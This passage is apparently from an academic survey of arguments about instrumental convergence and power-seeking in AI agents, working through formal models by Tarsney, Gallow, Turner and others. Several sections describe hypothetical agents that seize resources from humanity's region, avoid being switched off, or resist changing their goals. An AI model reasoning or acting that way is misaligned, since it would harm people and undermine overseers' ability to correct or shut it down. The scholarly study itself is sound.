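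A customer who prefers soup should accept no risk to go right, because the right counter offers her nothing extra. For this reason, Tarsney claims only that an agent *may* give something up for a position that is better by inclusion. This limit matters because many of the agents behind the 75 per cent figure were choosing at random between equally good options. If we add a 10 per cent risk of no lunch to the right counter, everyone who prefers soup goes left, and so do some agents who only slightly prefer curry. With utilities distributed as before, and no lunch worth 0 to everyone, the share going right is (1 − 0.1)/2, or 45 per cent. Even the tiniest risk would bring it just below half. Most agents might therefore choose an advantage when it carries no risk but refuse to take even a small risk to get it.

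The result is more robust if the more powerful position offers many more options. If the right counter served soup and nine other dishes, a random agent would go right 95 per cent of the time with no risk, and 81 per cent of the time with a 10 per cent risk of getting no lunch. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research because they depend on how we distribute the utilities, which his three conditions don't determine.

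For interiority, he can say that *every* agent with any preferences about the outcomes would accept some risk. Suppose a customer can have the voucher only by accepting some probability of being stuck with her least favourite dish. The customer least willing to take this risk is one who likes two dishes equally and hates the third. Her chance of a dish she likes is 2/3 without the voucher and 3/4 with it, so she should accept a risk of up to 1 − (2/3)/(3/4), which is one in nine. Someone who cares only about getting one particular dish should accept up to one in three. So a stranger who knew only that a customer had some preference among the dishes and maximised expected utility could predict that she would take a 10 per cent risk.

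That figure follows from the odds in the canteen and an assumption about how customers choose, and different odds would have given a different figure. Nobody could have found it by thinking about the meaning of "power". The propositions therefore differ from the claim that Gallow's cost-free power is useful, which holds whatever the world is like.

### Survival, information and Good's theorem

Tarsney also replies that the propositions cover several of the things that Bostrom and others have called convergent, including survival. A dead agent can't affect anything, so the only lottery available to it is whatever will happen without it. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have other options too. Survival is then better than death, both by inclusion and, usually, by interiority.

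He admits that this takes "a modicum of idealization". A living agent can't always reproduce the effects of its death by doing nothing. For example, a man whose life insurance pays his family only when he dies can't get them that money while he is alive. The two sets of lotteries then overlap, but neither contains the other, so Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply. A machine would be in a similar position if people would finish its task only after switching it off.

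Information works much like survival. Maria was choosing between the train, with an expected utility of 0.92, and her car, with 0.9. Suppose she can look up for free whether today's train is running late, and that the train's punctuality is unrelated to whether her car will break down. The train is on time eight times in ten, in which case she takes it and sees the whole ceremony. Otherwise she drives. Her expected utility rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. She could also take the train whatever she reads, so looking it up doesn't remove any of the lotteries she had before.

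The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note in 1967. If an agent maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs in the standard way, free information never makes its decision worse in expectation, and makes it better if there is some chance that what the agent learns will lead it to a better choice. The proof uses no difficult mathematics, but it answered a real question. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had challenged the view that probabilities are logical relations between evidence and hypotheses. On that view, a probability based on scanty evidence is as correct as one based on plentiful evidence, so it is unclear why anyone should collect more. Good answered that people who collect more evidence can expect to make better decisions.

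Tarsney uses Good's theorem as a precedent. Information is almost never completely free, but economists and philosophers still learn from the theorem, just as they learn from theorems about games that go on forever, although no real game does. He thinks inclusion and interiority could be useful idealisations in the same way.

Good's theorem is a useful precedent partly because it can fail. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion "clearly false" and traces the problem to the proof's presuppositions. For example, a reader who learns the ending of a detective novel loses some of the pleasure of reading it, so the information was not free. A witness who sees a burglar's face may be in danger as a result, so the information has changed her prospects as well as her beliefs. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem also fails for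 some agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise, such as someone who can say only that the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent.

If free information seems to do harm, one of Good's assumptions must be false in that case, and we can look for it. The same is true of Proposition 2. If a machine turns down a position that is better by interiority and that it could take without giving anything up, then either it doesn't maximise expected utility, or it doesn't care about any of the outcomes, or we have described its options wrongly. If we instead defined power as whatever helps the agent, we would have no such list of possible explanations to check.

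The propositions are weakest on resources. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power could make an agent more effective at *any* goal, in which case having more would be better by interiority. But he calls this connection "a bit more tenuous" because it requires a lot of idealisation. If money did nothing for even one kind of goal, such as the would-be monk's, it would be better by inclusion at most, and we have seen how little risk some agents would accept for that. He also concedes that real agents will rarely if ever face options that inclusion or interiority can rank, because most choices close off some possibilities that others leave open. Maria's £100 is better by inclusion if it is a gift, but if she has to work a shift for it, she loses the option of simply boarding the train, and the propositions don't apply.

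### Resources in a divided universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built resources into their model from the start, but they had to assume much more about the world. Their model divides the universe into separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions are available there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores each region by that region's final state alone and follows a strategy that gives the highest possible total score.

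Their theorems are about what the agent will do in a region it doesn't care about. Suppose that Maria's neighbour cares only about his boatyard and is indifferent to what happens on a nearby beach, where he could collect driftwood with a handcart. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the name "cheap lunch" for a plan that produces new resources in a region and gives back everything it borrows, as he would by returning the handcart. If the handcart would otherwise be idle, the theorems have the following consequences:

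- **Theorem 1.** At least one of the neighbour's best plans includes collecting driftwood. He may do it, because he loses nothing by it.
- **Theorem 2.** Suppose he can restore the boat to a score of 5 without any driftwood and 8 with it. Then *all* of his best plans include taking something from the beach.
- **Theorem 3.** Suppose he does care about the beach, but the difference between its best and worst states is worth at most 2 points to him. He gains 3 points from the driftwood, so all of his best plans still include taking something. If the difference were worth 4 points, the theorem would no longer apply.

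To show how far this could go, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which destroys the bit, or spend a unit of energy to flip one. It wants as many 1s as possible, but it can give more weight to some regions than to others. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1, 1, 0, and a second region reads 0, 0, 0. An agent that cares only about the second region will burn all three of the people's bits and use the energy to turn the second region into 1, 1, 1. If it left the people alone, it would have to burn one of the second region's 0s to flip another, and it would end up with a single 1 there.

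Caring about the people's region doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave it alone either. If the agent gives that region ten times the weight of the other, it will change the last bit and leave the people with 1, 1, 1. That is better by the agent's standard, but the people may have preferred 1, 1, 0. The agent leaves such a region untouched only if it can't improve or use the region without using many resources, for example because the region is already exactly as the agent wants it.

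These theorems are less general than they look. Theorem 1 covers only what the agent may do. Theorem 2 covers what it must do, but only if the resources would help this agent get a better result elsewhere. It therefore assumes that resources are useful, and shows that a perfect maximiser will take useful resources if it loses nothing by doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares thus assume an instance of the weak thesis and derive an instance of the pursuit claim. They also say that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to take resources, but their model, unlike Tarsney's, has no weighting of goals that could give "most" a meaning.

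How much the agent takes is also not settled. All of the neighbour's best plans might involve picking up a single plank. The agent in the Bit Universe strips whole regions because every bit there yields energy and the agent has enough 0s left to spend it on. If the first few planks were enough to finish the boat, the rest of the beach might be safe.

The theorems depend heavily on assumptions about the drawbacks of gaining resources. Extra resources never hurt the agent, because it can leave them unused, and nobody will envy it or try to rob it. It can act in every region at once, so acting in one never interrupts what it is doing in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate a "cheap lunch" with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. But their formal definition requires every step to preserve the resources that go into it, and making a solar panel doesn't. Most ways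 of getting rich are investments of this kind, so the theorems as stated don't cover them.

The agent's indifference to humanity matters just as much. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, observes that we already knew that agents who care nothing for humanity won't treat it well. He adds that someone has to choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and human designers would naturally give a large weight to the region where people live. The agent would then move resources into that region, which isn't obviously bad. He also points out that, instead of simply maximising a total, an agent could refuse to make certain trade-offs at all, as many moral philosophers think people should.

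He is right that the theorems give no reason to expect indifference. His point about the weights is less convincing, because the people who wanted 1, 1, 0 were no better off when the agent cared a great deal about their region. For them to benefit, it would have to care about the same features of the region as they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely by default, because human preferences are complicated. But, as Thorstad notes, that claim goes beyond their theorems, and nothing in the model represents what the people want.

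Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to use their model to check others' informal arguments, and it does reveal a mistake in one of them. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. But abundance elsewhere gives a machine no reason to leave the Earth's resources alone if it can use both. Tipler would need to show that a machine would lose more than it gained by taking them. Waser had argued that trade and cooperation are useful for many goals. In the model, the agent does trade, but only while it gains more from trading than it could by taking what it wants.

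The theorems apply only where an agent can take what it wants without any lasting loss. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that the Earth would not be worth a machine's effort, since every square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. They may be right, but this is their estimate and doesn't follow from the theorems. They also grant that an agent with limited knowledge and computing power might never find the plan that a perfect maximiser would follow, and that their model can't be used to predict when it would.

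## The case that it is a contingent claim and sometimes fails

These theorems depend on assumptions about what an agent can do, what it cares about and what it must give up to get resources. That suggests a third view, on which the weak thesis is true in some environments and false in others. The claim that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius is similar. It is true at sea level and false on a high mountain, so it isn't trivial, and knowing where it fails means knowing something about water and air pressure. On this view, the interesting part of the weak thesis is the conditions under which it holds.

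The weak thesis is about most goals, so a single exception does not show that it can fail. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to kill herself. Survival would not help her, but the thesis allows for such cases. A critic has to describe a situation in which a resource, an option or a piece of information does not help with most of the goals an agent might have.

### Even odds between any two acts

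Gallow starts from complete ignorance about what Sia wants. He calls each way things could turn out, for all she knows, a "world". Her desires give each world a number, which is higher the better the world satisfies her. He then draws these numbers at random, under three conditions. First, the expected number is the same for every world. Second, a world's number is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as the same amount below it. Third, learning the numbers for some worlds gives no information about the numbers for the rest.

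According to his Proposition 3, for any two acts A and B, Sia is then as likely to prefer A to B as B to A in a one-off decision. Any desires that lead her to prefer A can be reflected about the average, so that a world she liked 3 points more than average becomes one she likes 3 points less than average. The reflected desires are exactly as probable as the original ones, and they lead her to prefer B by the same margin. This holds whatever the acts are, even if A is buying a power station and B is dancing.

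This limits how predictable Sia can be. An act is her best choice only if it beats each of the others, and it has only an even chance of beating any one of them, so no act can be more likely than not to be her best choice. According to Proposition 5, if Sia has *n* acts to choose from, she also has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. This is because A's beating B is evidence that A is good, so A's chance of also beating C is at least a half, and multiplying these chances together gives at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

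The floor depends on how much detail the worlds contain. Gallow calls a decision a "grand world" decision if the description of each world includes which act Sia chose, so two acts can never lead to the same world. If the descriptions leave this out, she faces a "small world" decision, and there may be acts that she would never strictly prefer to all the others. For example, suppose she can pick any outcome for certain or take a random draw among them. If she cares only about the outcomes, she can't strictly prefer the draw to every other option. In a grand world decision she might, because she could also enjoy the surprise.

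### The biases that remain

Within these limits, Gallow finds that Sia's choices lean in certain directions. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. He proves this for grand worlds, with the extra assumption that her desires are normally distributed. He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world it could lead to, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

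Suppose a canteen sells a cheese sandwich and two mystery boxes. Each box is equally likely to contain either of two fillings, and all the fillings are different. The sandwich scores 1 on this measure, and each box scores √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71. A customer with random desires would choose the sandwich about 37 per cent of the time and each box about 32 per cent of the time. The value of a box is an average over two fillings, and averages are less often extreme, so a box is less likely than the sandwich to be the best option (and also less likely to be the worst). Gallow gives an example with three acts that leave different amounts to chance, where the corresponding figures are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

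This bias gives little support to Bostrom's list of convergent values. If Sia improved her own mind, she couldn't foresee what she would choose afterwards, so cognitive enhancement may well leave more to chance. Keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may also make the future less predictable than killing it would.

The second bias, towards keeping her desires as they are, does match an item on the list. Suppose Sia will choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change her desires so that she will certainly choose *a*. She could keep her desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*. If her liking for each of these three worlds is drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times in three. This holds even though she may care about the change itself. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other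 decisions, but not in all. For example, if her only goal is to press a certain button, and pressing it changes her goal, she should press it.

The third bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can take one of five prizes. The game offers her a different prize each day, and ends when she takes one. If all five are equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she passes up the first one is four in five. Gallow finds this bias in two kinds of agent. A "resolute" agent, which picks the best complete plan and sticks to it, leans towards waiting because most plans begin by waiting. A "sophisticated" agent, which predicts what it will want to do later and takes that into account, also leans towards waiting, because the first prize has to beat the best of the others.

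This can lead Sia to risk her life, although it looks like a bias towards survival because she can make no choices once she is dead. In another of his examples, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. She has only one plan for taking the safe option straight away, but many for playing at least once, which differ in when she stops. Other things equal, a resolute Sia is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. A sophisticated Sia is also more likely to play, though the effect is weaker.

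Gallow distinguishes "more likely" from "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. He is also unsure which way the biases point when the choice is whether to get rid of humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they fought back. A world without people might also contain fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on us. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis, by which he means the pursuit half, contains "some grains of truth" but is mostly false.

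### What an outcome records

A reader of an online draft of the paper objected that Proposition 3 compares only two plans at a time, whereas the claim about technology is that the best of *all* the available plans will probably include a step that improves it. For example, one plan might make a million small changes to the world, while another first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Under Proposition 3, random desires are equally likely to favour either plan. But the best plan overall could still be likely to include improving technology if most of the available plans do, just as a winning lottery ticket is likely to be blue if most tickets are blue, even though every ticket has the same chance of winning.

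The objection is sound, and Gallow's results about later choices already partly answer it, because they count plans. Earlier in the exchange, he had said that if improving technology opens up more choices, more plans will begin with it, which creates a bias in its favour. But those plans also leave more to chance, which creates a bias against it, and he did not know which bias would be stronger. As part of the objection, the reader suggested removing both biases by making the environment fully predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions whether or not it improves its technology. The reader thought better technology would still have an advantage.

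Whether the thesis holds depends on what the agent's goals are about. Suppose a machine can either repair a broken control panel or wave its arm, and then has to press one of three buttons. If it repairs the panel, the buttons turn a lamp red, green or blue, but if it waves its arm, the panel stays broken and all three buttons leave the lamp red. The machine has the same number of actions either way, and it knows what each one does.

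First, suppose the only outcomes are the three colours, each equally likely to be the machine's favourite. Two thirds of the possible goals favour green or blue, and a machine with one of those goals repairs the panel. A machine that favours red is indifferent, so it repairs the panel half the time. Overall, the machine repairs the panel five times in six. Tarsney's model works this way if we describe outcomes by colour alone, which explains why he finds that having more options available is an advantage.

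Gallow would describe each world so that it includes what the machine did. This gives six histories: a repair or a wave, followed by one of three buttons. If the machine's liking for each history is drawn independently from the same distribution, all six are equally likely to be its favourite. Three of them include the repair, so the machine repairs the panel only half the time. The pursuit claim then fails, and so does the weak thesis, because half of the possible goals would do better with the panel broken, even if somebody else offered to mend it for free.

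Gallow defends his fuller descriptions by noting that real agents live in the real world, where their choices are part of what happens. If Sia most wants to calculate digits of pi, we shouldn't assume that she is willing to stop calculating for a while to turn humanity's atoms into something else. He notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares, among others, begin by assuming small worlds.

He is right that an agent may care about how it gets what it wants. But his third condition goes much further, implying that a machine's liking for a red lamp after a repair is no evidence of its liking for one after a wave. Other readers of the draft thought it more natural to expect similar worlds to have similar values. Suppose the machine cares mostly about the colour but slightly about the route. If it favours green or blue, it still repairs the panel. If it favours red, only one of its four routes includes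 the repair. It therefore repairs the panel with a probability of 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or 3/4.

So the same panel gives figures of 83, 75 or 50 per cent, depending on how much the machine cares about the route. An agent that has learned to dislike certain methods, such as lying, cares about the route, but one that wants only a certain final state does not. We would have to find out which kind of agent we were dealing with, because we can't work out the right figure from logic or the meaning of "useful".

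### Counting relabelled goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for features of an environment that would make keeping options open best for most goals. They used Markov decision processes, as Russell did for his coffee robot. They took any assignment of rewards to states, rather than choosing a goal, and counted how many ways of shuffling the rewards would favour each act.

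Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle in either a library or a workshop. It maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only the state where it ends up matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. The off state has the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the robot does best by staying on. The count is the same for any three different numbers, so we don't need to know how the rewards were chosen.

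The general results use the idea of a copy. A robot's future, in their model, is a record of how often it will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. One act's set of possible futures contains a copy of another's if we can swap the names of some states so that the second set fits inside the first. In the example, swapping "off" and "library" turns the future of the switched-off robot into one that a working robot could have. Thorstad summarises two of the theorems:

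- **States with more options have more power.** If the futures available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power on most ways of shuffling the rewards. The power of a state is roughly the reward an agent could expect to collect after leaving it, averaged over the rewards we think possible.
- **Preserving options tends to be optimal.** If one act leads to a region whose futures contain a copy of those in the region another act leads to, and no third act reaches either region, the first act is at least as likely to be optimal on most ways of shuffling the rewards.

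"Most" here means that at least as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, so the guaranteed share can be as low as half. In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the figure for one toy environment to at least three quarters. They suggested that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best to die immediately.

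These theorems are conditional. According to Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the tendency comes from symmetries in the environment. Turner and colleagues say that such symmetries exist in many environments where something could shut down or destroy the agent. They don't say this of all such environments, and Turner himself published an example in which the more powerful option is the wrong one for most goals.

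*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* describes a school-leaver who can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or to college. Trade school gives her more power because it keeps all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a two-in-three chance that her favourite needs only college, in which case she should go there straight away. The second theorem doesn't apply because the timing is different. College leads directly to two careers and trade school to only one, so no change of names can fit the college futures inside the trade-school ones.

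A position can have more power and still be worse for most goals, because power is an average over goals. Suppose two careers are open to everyone, a very short detour through trade school adds another, and each career is worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to each person. The best of three careers is worth 0.75 on average, and the best of two is worth about 0.67, so trade school gives people more power. But only a third of people prefer the added career and gain a lot from the detour, while everyone else loses a little time.

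As with the canteen counters, even a tiny delay changes what most people do. If the detour added no time and people indifferent to it chose at random, two thirds of all school-leavers would start at trade school. With the smallest delay, only one third would.

Turner concluded that no theorem could show that agents always head for the states with the most power or resources, because such states are sometimes too far out of the way. He still thought it likely that agents tend to seek more control over the future from wherever they start. In May 2023 he added a harsher note to an earlier post on the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of the role reward functions play in training.

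Thorstad uses the counting argument to support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, though it can move freely between any two of them. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, its futures contain a copy of those available outside, and the second theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the rewards favour going in. In the robot example, the choice was between the off state, the library and the workshop, and the off state was best in a third of the shuffles. If a Dreamland of 98 states replaced the off state, it would contain the best destination in 98 per cent of the shuffles.

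He thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive options. If they accept that agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because designers could tell their agents about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they give up the method of counting states, which was their reason for thinking that agents would avoid being switched off.

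The second reply is better, because an agent that doesn't care about sheep has no reason to prefer counting 98 of them to counting 97. But a defender who gives it can still say that we should count only the differences that an agent might plausibly care about, and that the world outside Dreamland contains far more of those. This is reasonable, but it relies on a view about which goals are plausible. That view can't come from the theorem, because shuffling gives a difference between two sheep as much weight as the difference between a library and a workshop.

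### When having more is worse

The school-leaver's extra options were useless to most people, but the only harm came from the time it took to get them. Gallow has a similar example in which Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If she stopped to develop new technology or hoard resources, the milk would arrive later. This is a problem for the pursuit claim but not for the weak thesis, because a fast car would still help Sia if somebody gave her one at the door.

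An advantage challenges the weak thesis only if it can do harm even when it is free, as information can. In Gallow's *Pay for Ignorance*, Sia wants only paperclips, and at the end of a game she can hand over one paperclip or keep it. The day before, an infallible predictor studied her program. If it predicted that she would hand the paperclip over, it has already given her 100. Before she decides, the predictor will tell her its prediction unless she gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant.

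Suppose Sia is an evidential decision theorist, meaning that she chooses whichever act she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. If she knows the prediction, handing over the paperclip leaves her with one fewer, so she keeps it. The predictor foresaw this and gave her nothing, so she ends up with 0. If she doesn't know the prediction, learning that she hands over the paperclip would be excellent news, because it would mean she had already received 100. She hands it over and is left with 99, or 9 if she gave up 90 to avoid learning the prediction. A sophisticated Sia can work this out in advance, so she gives up the 90, even though she could have learned the prediction for free.

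The case is peculiar, and it depends on Sia's decision theory. If she considered only what her act would cause, she would keep the paperclip whether or not she knew the prediction, and would gain nothing by paying to stay ignorant. The case doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because what Sia will learn affects what the predictor has already given her, and Good's proof doesn't allow for that. But it shows that the usefulness of free information depends on whether anyone is predicting the agent.

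A resolute Sia would listen to the prediction and hand over the paperclip anyway, which would leave her with 99 paperclips instead of the 9 she has if she gives up 90 to avoid hearing it. A Sia who could bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast, would also end up with 99. Losing the ability to change her mind is therefore worth 90 paperclips to her.

The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about conflicts between people, with no infallible predictors: a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up an option. The game of chicken is a simple illustration. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Their payoffs are as follows:

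| | **Second driver swerves** | **Second driver goes straight** |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3 each | First gets 2, second gets 4 |
| **First driver goes straight** | First gets 4, second gets 2 | 0 each |

If neither driver can commit to anything, the game has an equilibrium in which each swerves with probability 2/3. Against an opponent who does this, swerving is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2, or about 2.67, and going straight is worth the same (2/3 × 4), so neither driver can do better by changing strategy alone.

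Now suppose the first driver's steering wheel comes off, so he can no longer swerve, and the second driver sees it happen. She can swerve and get 2 or go straight and get 0, so she swerves, and the first driver gets 4. Losing an option has raised his payoff from 2.67 to 4. This holds whether the payoffs stand for money, votes, paperclips or anything else the drivers want, as long as their preferences have this pattern.

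The result depends on what the other driver knows and can do. If she doesn't notice the missing wheel and goes on swerving two thirds of the time, the first driver gets 2.67, just as before. If both drivers lose their wheels, they crash. The example is consistent with Tarsney's propositions, because his model fixes the chances attached to each branch, whereas here the second driver changes her behaviour when she sees what the first can do. So the lotteries available to the first driver without a wheel are not a subset of those he had with one.

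A defender of the weak thesis might say that the driver has gained power, since he can now force his opponent off the road. But on this account we know that losing the wheel gave him power only because it got him a better result, so "power" again means whatever helps. A better defense is that *being able to* throw the wheel away is a useful option. It often is, but this driver's wheel fell off without his choosing it, and he was better off than a driver whose wheel was firmly attached.

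How much this matters for the weak thesis depends on how often agents face others who watch them and respond. An agent that bargains with people or other machines might often get better terms by having fewer options, but an agent alone has no one to influence by giving options up.

### Helpful compared with what?

To say that the missing wheel helped, we had to compare the driver's payoff with what he would otherwise have got. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin asks what the comparison should be when we say that an act promotes a goal. He finds that a natural answer, that the act makes the goal more likely than it would be otherwise, fails on every obvious reading of "otherwise".

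Comparing an act with doing nothing gives the wrong result when doing nothing is the only way to promote a goal. Suppose Artie has applied for a job that he will get if he does nothing and lose if he so much as sends an email. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make the goal more likely than doing nothing does. Comparing an act with not doing it also gives the wrong result in some cases. Suppose a letter to either the head of department or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and he will write to the dean if he doesn't write to the head. Writing to the head then guarantees him the job but makes no difference to his chances of getting it.

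A third option is to compare the chances after the act with the chances just before it. Suppose Artie, who now has the job, wants tenure. He has a 95 per cent chance of it if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes sporadically and almost none if he never publishes. He is conscientious, with an 88 per cent chance of publishing regularly and a 10 per cent chance of publishing sporadically, so his overall chance of tenure is about 91 per cent. It drops to 75 per cent if he then publishes sporadically. On this account, publishing sporadically works against his getting tenure, which Sharadin finds absurd.

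His solution is to name the alternative. Sporadic publication promotes tenure *rather than* no publication, but not rather than regular publication. Claims about what an agent has reason to do also need a stated alternative. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by eating poison. This gives nobody a reason to avoid Brett unless people and poison are likely to be his only options.

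Sharadin then asks the same question about a superintelligent agent and "extreme levels" of physical resources. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this is only dangerous if those are the agent's only options. It could usually settle for a moderate amount, and he suggests, not entirely seriously, that we could make sure of this by giving every agent a basic income. It would be much more worrying if acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promoted almost any goal, but he thinks this is false. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, having a million dollars makes him no more likely to succeed than having one dollar.

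The gum example is a better objection to the claim that acquiring extreme resources is useful than to the claim that having them is. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips could always use slightly more resources to recheck its count. A million dollars might similarly help someone get gum in unlikely cases, such as when another customer has just bought the last packet and has to be persuaded to sell it. So on a strict reading of "more likely", having extreme resources may promote even very modest goals. But the increase in likelihood would be tiny, and someone who tried to earn the million first would not get any gum today.

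## Whether usefulness predicts what an agent will do

People often don't pursue things that would be useful to them. A million dollars might slightly improve someone's chance of getting a stick of gum, but nobody would predict that a person who wants gum will try to make a million dollars. Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire and Thorstad doesn't rob banks, although more money would be useful to both. An observer who knew only the weak thesis would have no grounds for predicting what either man will do.

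### What a forecast needs

Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 0.7 to her present life, 0.9 to life as a billionaire, even after the work of becoming one, and 0.5 to life after twenty years of failing to get rich. If her chance of success is *p*, trying has an expected utility of 0.9*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is more than 0.7 only if *p* is above a half. The weak thesis concerns only the comparison between 0.9 and 0.7, but whether she should try also depends on her chance of success and how bad failure would be.

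Thorstad has a different reason for not robbing a bank. He stipulates that he would get away with it, but his other values stop him.

Both men at least have goals and think about how to achieve them. A chess program plays better on a faster processor, but it doesn't try to buy one, because it chooses only between chess moves. Thorstad notes that many arguments that agents will pursue what is useful to them depend on the assumption that we can model artificial agents as having goals and optimising for them, often by maximising expected utility. He thinks this assumption may not be obvious.

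To get from "this would help the agent" to "the agent will try to get it", an observer therefore has to add several auxiliary assumptions, which are further assumptions that a thesis needs before it yields an observable prediction:

- The agent has goals, sees that the thing would serve them, and acts on what it sees.
- Getting the thing doesn't cost the agent more than the thing is worth to it.
- The attempt is likely enough to succeed, given what failure would cost.
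- Nothing else that the agent values rules out the methods available.

Sometimes all four are easy to grant. If someone drops a £20 note on a busy pavement, we can predict that a passer-by will soon pick it up, without knowing what that person would spend it on. Picking it up takes a second and rarely fails, and few people have scruples about it. The forecast depends on these facts as well as on money being useful for many different goals.

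People have told Gallow that a superintelligent agent would meet the second condition more easily, because resources and technology would cost it much less than they cost us. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. His reply is right about some costs but not all. A fast typist spends fewer minutes on a letter than a slow one, regardless of how she would rather spend them, and greater ability could save a machine time and energy in the same way. But greater ability doesn't reduce the cost of an act that the agent dislikes for its own sake, so being better at robbing banks wouldn't make Thorstad any keener to rob one.

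### Two tickets and no common scale

Suppose we grant the observer all four assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility, its options require no sacrifice, those options are certain to work, and the agent doesn't care how it gets what it wants. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that the observer may still be unable to predict which of two advantages the agent will choose.

Imagine again the canteen that serves soup, curry or pie at random. It now offers each customer one of two tickets. The red ticket lets her rule out one dish, leaving even odds on the other two. The blue ticket lets her name a dish and raises its probability to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the other two.

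One customer is allergic to pie and likes the other two dishes equally, so her utilities are 0 for pie and 1 for each of the others. With the red ticket she rules out pie and has an expected utility of 1. With the blue ticket her expected utility is at most 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so she takes the red. Another customer likes only curry, so his utilities are 1 for curry and 0 for each of the others. His probability of getting curry is at most 1/2 with the red ticket and 3/5 with the blue, so he takes the blue.

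Most people fall somewhere in between. If a customer's favourite dish is worth 1, her least favourite 0 and the remaining one *m*, the red ticket is worth (1 + *m*)/2 to her and the blue one 3/5 + *m*/5. The two are equal when *m* is 1/3, so she should take the red ticket if *m* is higher and the blue one if it is lower. If the utilities of the three dishes are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, two thirds of customers will take the red ticket. But if nearly all customers like only one dish, nearly all of them will take the blue one.

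Both crowds can satisfy the conditions that define a random agent, as long as each dish is equally likely to be the favourite and a few customers have other tastes. Ranking red above blue therefore gives the wrong forecast for the fussy crowd, and ranking blue above red gives the wrong one for crowds that are easier to please. Ranking the tickets equally doesn't help, because neither crowd is evenly split between them. Tarsney concludes that no ranking that compares *every* pair of situations can predict choices for all such distributions of goals.

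He considers a natural measure of power that would rank every pair. It is the highest probability that the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all the sets. The red ticket scores about 0.69 and the blue one 0.65, because the red ticket is better at guaranteeing one of two dishes and the blue one is better at securing a particular dish. Red confers more power on this measure, but the fussy eaters would still not take it.

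The result doesn't refute the weak thesis. Either ticket is better than no ticket for every customer who has any preference among the dishes, so both are useful for almost any goal. But to predict which one a customer will take, we also need to know something about where her preferences came from, such as whether the canteen is next to a school for fussy children. The result doesn't refute Tarsney's four notions of power either, because none of them ranks options like these two tickets.

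### When almost everything is within reach

Tarsney thinks power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of getting nearly all of it. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the canteen, this would be a gold ticket that always gets its holder the dish she names. It is worth 1 to everyone, and no other position can be worth more.

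Some customers would take a large risk to get it. The man who likes only curry can get 3/5 from the blue ticket, so he should accept up to a 40 per cent chance of getting a dish he hates. A customer whose second choice is worth 1/3 gets 2/3 from either ordinary ticket and should accept a risk of up to one in three. But the woman who is allergic to pie should accept no risk, because the red ticket already guarantees her a dish she likes as much as any.

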